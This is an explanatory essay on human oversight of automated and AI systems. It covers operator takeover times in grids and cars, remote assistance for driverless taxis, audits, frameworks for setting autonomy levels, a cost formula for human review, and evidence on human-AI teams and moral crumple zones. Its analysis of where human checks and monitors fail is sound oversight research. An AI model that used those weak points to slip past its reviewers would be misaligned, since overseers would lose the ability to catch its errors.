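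Now suppose that two lines fail within a minute of each other. Their power shifts to a third line, whose protective equipment will disconnect it in 20 seconds, and other lines may then fail too. The operator still needs about 15 minutes. Training might halve that, but she would still be too late. The original limits required the software to return control to her in this situation, which would leave her formally in charge while nobody was controlling the district.

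This case needs an automatic safe state, a condition that the system can reach without help and that remains tolerable until a person is ready. A car can often stop at the side of the road, but a power network can't switch itself off. The utility might instead arrange in advance to cut the supply to two factories whose contracts allow it. Automatic equipment would do this within seconds, stop all further switching and then call the operator. She would then have perhaps an hour to restore the supply, using her judgement. Sharma and Pursiainen would similarly automate the prevention of cascading failures, where people are physically too slow, but require human approval to restore service.

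An average response time isn't enough for this test, because both sides of the inequality vary. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, propose measuring how often people would finish too late across a range of situations. They would accept a failure rate below 0.1%. Practice drills can hardly prove that a control room meets this standard, since 95% confidence would require about 3,000 drills without a failure. Sherry and Bashatah suggest simulating the procedures instead, although the result then depends on the assumed response times.

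They also criticise the response times that aviation regulators use. Under American guidance, test pilots wait a set time before responding to a fault in the automatic controls, to represent a normal delay. The guidance allows one second for detection and three for reaction, and the three-second figure dates from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know in advance what will go wrong, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight.

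Sherry and Bashatah also examined 48 road crashes, 35 of which had usable data. In seven of the ten rear-end crashes with data, no response could have prevented the collision, because the vehicle was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late. In the other three, the driver should have braked harder. The sample is small, and in at least one crash the only automation they list is a collision warning, so these proportions may not hold for self-driving cars. The crashes still show why investigators should check whether a person had enough time to step in before blaming her for not doing so.

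### How long do drivers take?

Researchers have measured takeover times far more often in cars than in control rooms. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In a typical study, people sat in a driving simulator while the automation drove. An alert or a hazard then appeared, and the researchers measured how long people took to brake, steer or press a button.

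The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may have been able to respond sooner. People generally take longer when they have more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency.

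Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert with sound instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

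Practice effects make the overall mean hard to apply to real driving. A participant who has just done one takeover expects another, but a real driver may not have had an alert for months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Individual drivers can also be slower than the range suggests, because each of the 520 figures is an average for a group. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants may have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing dangerous was happening. A car that allowed every driver 2.72 seconds would not give the slower ones enough time.

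Touching the controls is also only the first step in a safe takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. At that point, the driver may not yet understand the traffic around her, and she still has to complete the manoeuvre.

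For this reason, they recommend adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. Across the studies they tabulate, researchers recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. The average buffer was six seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Even that may be too short, because in eight of their 11 studies the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers couldn't tell whether drivers would have done better with more. But drivers may take very early alerts for false alarms and ignore them.

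Some cars give the driver far too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars that drifted out of their lane when they reached the limits of their automation. One alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest group average in the meta-analysis. A driver already watching the road might have corrected the steering, but one relying on the alert would have had almost no chance to do so.

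### Remote staff for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, but companies employ people who can help it from a distance. In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these people do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its vehicles must remain safe even if nobody answers their requests. A truck might pull off the freeway, for example, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The letters from the taxi companies describe these powers:

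| Company | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposed choices or suggest others |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car at 2 mph out of a fast lane, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. At all five companies, the car handles emergencies itself. Remote staff mostly help when the car is stuck or uncertain, such as at a confusing road closure.

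Waymo's staff don't watch particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but the figure is a poor measure of workload because some cars are parked and each request goes to whichever agent is free. Waymo treats its actual ratio of staff to vehicles as a trade secret. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

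Waymo's figures rule out constant remote driving, but they don't show how often the cars need help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time, which leaves less than two minutes of staff time per trip. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds, and at ten seconds each, the staff could still help about ten times on every trip. The figures therefore don't establish Human Progress's conclusion that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input.

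That rate would also show how many vehicles one person can safely support. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, says that all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would mislead, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. The company could avoid this by publishing how often an answer changed what the car did, a figure Markey had also requested. Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

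Markey's office also worries about connection delays. The average one-way delays that companies disclosed range from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Such delays matter a great deal when someone drives a car remotely. Tesla's staff may do this as a last resort, but the company did not disclose its delay. Delays matter much less for advice. At 30 mph, a car travels about three metres during a quarter-second delay, but about 130 metres while a person spends ten seconds studying the scene. Remote advice is too slow for emergencies even over a perfect connection, so the car has to be safe without it.

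The companies say their cars will reject unsafe advice. However, Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does reveal a weakness in the safeguard, because a car that asks a question when it is uncertain may have difficulty recognising a wrong answer.

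### Audits, investigations and withdrawal

The utility's software carries out 1,000 switching actions a month in the eastern district, and the operator has time to examine 60 of them. If ten of the 1,000 broke a limit and she picks her sample at random, she has a 46% chance of seeing at least one of them. To raise that to 95%, she would have to examine about 260 actions.

A simple program can compare all 1,000 actions with the written limits in seconds, so her time is better spent looking for problems that the limits don't cover. Part of her sample should be random, and the rest should be cases where the software nearly reached a limit, called for help or did something unusual. Someone should also check how she answered its calls. Tesla audits a selection of its remote sessions every week, and Waymo had an outside organisation, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance programme in 2025.

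An incident can happen even when the software keeps to every limit. Suppose the software is limited to six switching actions an hour. During a storm it uses all six, and a village loses power for two hours when a seventh would have kept the lights on. An investigator will find nothing to correct by checking only whether the software followed its rules, so she also has to ask whether the rules were right. The utility might then allow more actions during storms, or require a call whenever the cap blocks a useful one.

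Records of calls can lead to similar improvements. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% in early 2026, after it improved the car's ability to change lanes and avoid such obstacles. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the cars now need less help overall.

The utility should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the software, because that decision will be harder once the staff depend on the software. It might return the software to the supervisory role after any attempt to open a hospital line, until someone has found the cause. But withdrawal requires staff who can do the work themselves. If nobody on the night shift has run the eastern district by hand in the past year, the utility can't safely withdraw the software at night.

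## How should the level be chosen, and when does a human check help?

A utility that withdraws its software from one role has to choose another, and the right role can differ from task to task. It might let the software regroup busbars alone but require approval before it cuts off a factory. These are the main factors in that choice:

| Factor | What to ask | How it affects the level |
|---|---|---|
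| Severity | How much harm would a wrong action do? | Greater harm justifies a stronger check |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the action before the harm spreads? | A quick, tested undo allows more autonomy |
| Time available | Could a person understand the situation and act in time? | If not, the system needs automatic safeguards instead of approval |
| Ease of checking | How much work does it take to tell a right action from a wrong one? | Cheap checks make human review effective, and software can often do them too |
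| The AI's accuracy | How often is it wrong on this task? | Frequent errors call for less autonomy |
| The person's accuracy | How many of the AI's errors does she catch, and how many right actions does she reject? | If she catches few errors, her approval adds little |
| Joint accuracy | Do the two together do better than either alone? | If not, one of them should do the task, or they should divide it |

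The choice of level should depend on how much time the operator has to check a decision, as well as on how severe a mistake would be. If two lines fail at once, the eastern district could lose power, but the operator can't respond in time, so requiring her approval would only cause delay. If the software proposes closing a substation for a week of maintenance, a mistake could be just as severe, but she has days to check the proposal.

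### How two frameworks set the level

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns similar factors into a rule for AI systems that write, defend and test software. Because security systems have opponents, the rule also includes whether an attacker could influence the information the system acts on. The table shows a simplified version of the rule.

| Highest level allowed | Conditions | Example |
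|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Little harm, a fast automatic undo, a reliable independent check and little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Autonomy within set limits, with a human veto | All but one of the conditions above, or too little time for human review plus either an easy undo or a reliable check | Blocking a suspicious source temporarily |
| Human approval of each action | Serious harm or no easy undo, with enough time for an informed review | Changing the code that controls logins |
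| Advice only | No reliable check, and either serious harm or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

People always make some decisions themselves, including changing what the system is supposed to do, widening its limits and disabling a safeguard.

Under this rule, one job can span several levels. An agent that looks for security flaws may attack an isolated copy of a company's website within set limits, but it needs specific permission to attack the live one. A company that asks only whether its testing agent should be autonomous would miss that difference.

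Ghanem leaves each organisation to decide which harms are serious and which actions are easy to undo, so two companies could follow the rule and choose different levels for the same action. The factors also don't include what share of errors the reviewer catches, so an action could require approval because it is dangerous and there is time to review it, even if nobody on the staff can review it well. Ghanem separately requires reviewers to have enough skill, time and information, and does not count them as oversight if they don't.

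For infrastructure such as power and water, Sharma and Pursiainen would automate emergency responses, require human approval to restore service, have people supervise AI that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, and put people in command during a crisis. They expect one organisation to use several of these arrangements at once. In a blackout, software could keep balancing the load while people decide which district gets power back first.

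They concede that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis. They base their case for human command more on the limits of AI trained on past events, and on the need for someone to be accountable for choices such as which district has to wait.

### Where developers draw the line

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers by the most autonomy the developer would allow the AI, and two researchers checked a sample.

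In 74% of the answers, AI could do no more than produce work that needed the developer's approval before taking effect. Another 10% let AI decide while the developer kept a veto, and 16% accepted full automation.

The level of AI autonomy that developers accepted depended heavily on the type of work. Compared with writing code, the odds of accepting a higher level were about two thirds lower for work such as mentoring and communication, and about two thirds higher for testing, code review and security. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions, while those who found it mentally demanding were more willing. Developers who had experience with AI or tolerated risk also tended to accept more autonomy.

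These are preferences from one company that encourages AI use, and they don't show which level is safe. Errors may be hard to spot in demanding tasks, so developers may be most willing to stop deciding when a careful decision matters most.

The survey also gives a reason not to leave the choice of level entirely to each user. The tasks and traits that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explain only about 7% of the variation in the survey answers, while other consistent differences between individuals explain a further 42%. Two developers on the same team could therefore give the same agent very different amounts of freedom.

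### What is one human check worth?

An employer can combine most of the factors into one estimate. Suppose the online bookshop uses AI to pay its suppliers' invoices, and a clerk checks each payment before it goes out.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the AI's outputs that are wrong | 2% |
| c | Share of those errors that the clerk catches and corrects | 60% |
| L | Loss from an error that gets through | $1,000 |
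| f | Share of right outputs that she wrongly overrides | 3% |
| M | Loss from a wrongful override | $100 |
| k | Cost of one check | $1 |

The average value of a check is

pcL − (1 − p)fM − k

The three terms are, in order, the loss she prevents, the loss she causes and the cost of her time. Here they give $12 − $2.94 − $1, a gain of about $8 per invoice.

If she catches only 14% of errors, the first term falls to $2.80 and the check loses about $1. That is roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused. The check breaks even when

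c = ((1 − p)fM + k) ÷ pL

which is about 20% in this example. The bookshop would be better off without a clerk who catches fewer errors than that, even though she catches some.

The break-even point rises as the AI improves:

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the clerk must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.4% | Almost 100% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer must therefore catch a larger share of its errors for the check to help, although people tend to miss a larger share as errors become rarer. When each error costs more, the reviewer can catch a smaller share and the check still helps. If an error cost $20,000, the clerk would need to catch only about 20% of errors, even at an error rate of 0.1%.

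As in the control room, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a human check helps. The AI alone gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong. The clerk corrects 12 of those errors but also overrides about 29 correct payments, so together they get about 37 wrong. The bookshop still saves about $8,000, because each error she catches would have cost ten times as much as each one she adds.

### How to measure the catch rate

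The estimate depends on an accurate value for c, and planted errors can overstate how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose half of the invoices are easy and half are hard, and the clerk misses 20% of errors on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. If the bookshop plants errors evenly across both kinds, she will miss 40% of them and appear to have a catch rate of 60%. Her actual catch rate is lower if real errors occur more often on the hard invoices.

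But the AI is also more likely to make errors on the hard invoices. If 18 of its 20 errors are on those, she misses about 11 of the 20, and her real catch rate is 44%. The check is then worth about $5 instead of $8.

To detect this problem, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by her miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of one means the AI and the reviewer fail independently. For the clerk, the ratio is 56% divided by 40%, or 1.4. To calculate it, the bookshop has to find the AI errors she missed, perhaps by having an accountant rework a sample of invoices from scratch.

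### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats errors as separate events, but one fault can affect many cases. If an update makes the AI read euros as dollars, every invoice from a French publisher will be wrong. A clerk who notices this on the third invoice can prevent hundreds of errors, so her check is worth far more than the formula implies. If she doesn't recognise the problem, she may approve all the wrong invoices.

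It also leaves out appeals. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit. A rejected applicant may have a doctor's letter that the system never saw, and she needs someone who can read it and change the decision. Even if the office finds that reviewing every case loses money, it may still owe her that opportunity.

Legitimacy is another reason to involve a human, and it doesn't depend on accuracy. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites the principle that government decisions should respond to a person's individual circumstances, and evidence that people find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. Someone who loses a benefit could reasonably object that no official considered her case, even if the software is right more often than officials are.

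The result also depends on whose losses the employer counts. If the welfare office counts only its own costs, a wrongful refusal may look like a saving.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Many employers assume that a person and an AI system together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

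On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding a person where the AI was better lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

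Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the pattern. The researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation is plausible, but the review didn't test it. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly concern assistive AI.

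The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone when people chose between fixed options. They did better at creating things such as text or images, although their gain over the better partner was not statistically significant.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the experiments predate today's language models, and that human-AI combinations can fail in ways other than over-reliance. In one radiology study, AI predictions didn't improve doctors' average performance, because the doctors gave them too little weight.

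In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their 2024 review with *AutoAnalysis*, a larger one limited to generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two reviews' intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that combinations have become worse.

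Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. A company that runs the usual trial, comparing staff with AI to staff without it, would also not learn whether the staff improved on the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and warn that the agents may have missed studies or extracted wrong numbers.

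A person and an AI together can still do better than either would separately. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared stock decisions made by people, by a language model, and by people with the model's help, all using a conventional optimisation algorithm. People with the model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), the result of combining them depends on how much the person's errors overlap with the AI's, and on how reliably the person is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

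Dividing the work may help more than having a person review all of it. In the 2026 review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Sterz and colleagues describe one way to divide decisions between an AI and a person. The AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose from all possible answers.

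A reviewer can still be useful when the AI is more accurate than she is. Most of these experiments measured overall performance, and by that measure the bookshop's clerk would also look like a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors. They call for measures that weight errors by their severity.

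### Can a human check give false reassurance?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm when the oversight doesn't work. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms, and concluded that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have to improve or reject.

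In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's concerns about errors and fairness remain.

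Discretion can also introduce errors. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

However, Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed. This evidence weakens the claim that people can't oversee AI effectively, but it doesn't justify assuming that they can.

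Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. These requirements go further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but they wouldn't ban government algorithms or remove people from decisions.

Ineffective oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had put it into use.

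In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Headlines blamed human error. The poor design of the control room and the managers' neglect of maintenance got less attention.

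Certification can create the same problem. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. Elish applies this argument to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

Operators don't always take unfair blame, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often they do. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for example, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known.

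Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, but she objects to holding them responsible for more than they could control. Before creating a supervisory job, an employer can ask whether the supervisor could do everything right and still be unable to prevent the accident. If so, the supervisor's presence isn't a safeguard.

### Should software do the checking instead?

If human review is weak, automated checks could replace it. Software can compare every invoice with the original order without tiring. In a 2025 contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found.

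A good automated check can also remove the reason for a human one. Suppose the bookshop adds software that stops nine out of ten wrong payments. Of 1,000 invoices, about 982 now reach the clerk, and only two are wrong. If she still catches 60% of errors and overrides 3% of right payments, her check loses nearly $3 per invoice. When there are many actions, Ghanem expects auditing a sample to catch more errors than approving each one, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

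The automated check must not share the AI's weaknesses. Ghanem cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Combining three versions by majority vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the versions still had failures in common, especially where the instructions were difficult or ambiguous. Another study found that the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable. A second AI model may therefore be a weaker check than its accuracy suggests. Conventional tools, such as a program that compares totals, don't share a language model's weaknesses, but they detect only the faults they were built to find.

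Automated checks also need a standard to check against. Software can determine whether the welfare office's AI applied the eligibility rules correctly, but not whether those rules treat people fairly.

Ghanem would therefore have people decide what a system should do, answer for its results, and stop it when its own checks may have failed. None of these tasks requires approving individual actions. The responsible person would be a manager who controls the system's purpose and limits.

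One reason to keep someone accountable is that people take more care over a decision if they expect to have to justify it. The case also depends on current law, as Ghanem acknowledges, because a country could allocate responsibility differently. This arrangement would meet much of Elish's objection, provided the manager has real authority. A manager who holds the title while the sales department decides when to launch is in the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island.

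### Will better-aligned AI make oversight obsolete?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the need for human oversight will fade as AI systems become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people intend. They argue that the strong version of the opposing view assumes advances that nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also consider perfect agents neither realistic nor desirable, partly because an agent that adapts to many users has to deal with conflicting needs. They don't expect training on users' preferences to solve the problem either, because tired supervisors' approvals are unreliable.

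The legal argument is the weakest of these, because legislators can repeal a requirement that no longer serves a purpose. The argument about conflicting needs is stronger. The bookshop wants to pay its suppliers late, and they want their money early. An agent that follows the bookshop's wishes perfectly will still give the suppliers cause to complain, and someone has to decide whose interests come first.

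For routine checks, however, the optimists may well be right. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%, the clerk's check would lose about $3.40 per invoice, and the bookshop should stop checking every payment. The shop would still need to know that the rate had stayed low. If it rose to 2%, a random sample of 150 invoices would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Since the clerk recognises only 60% of errors, she would have to check about 250 invoices to have the same chance of finding one.
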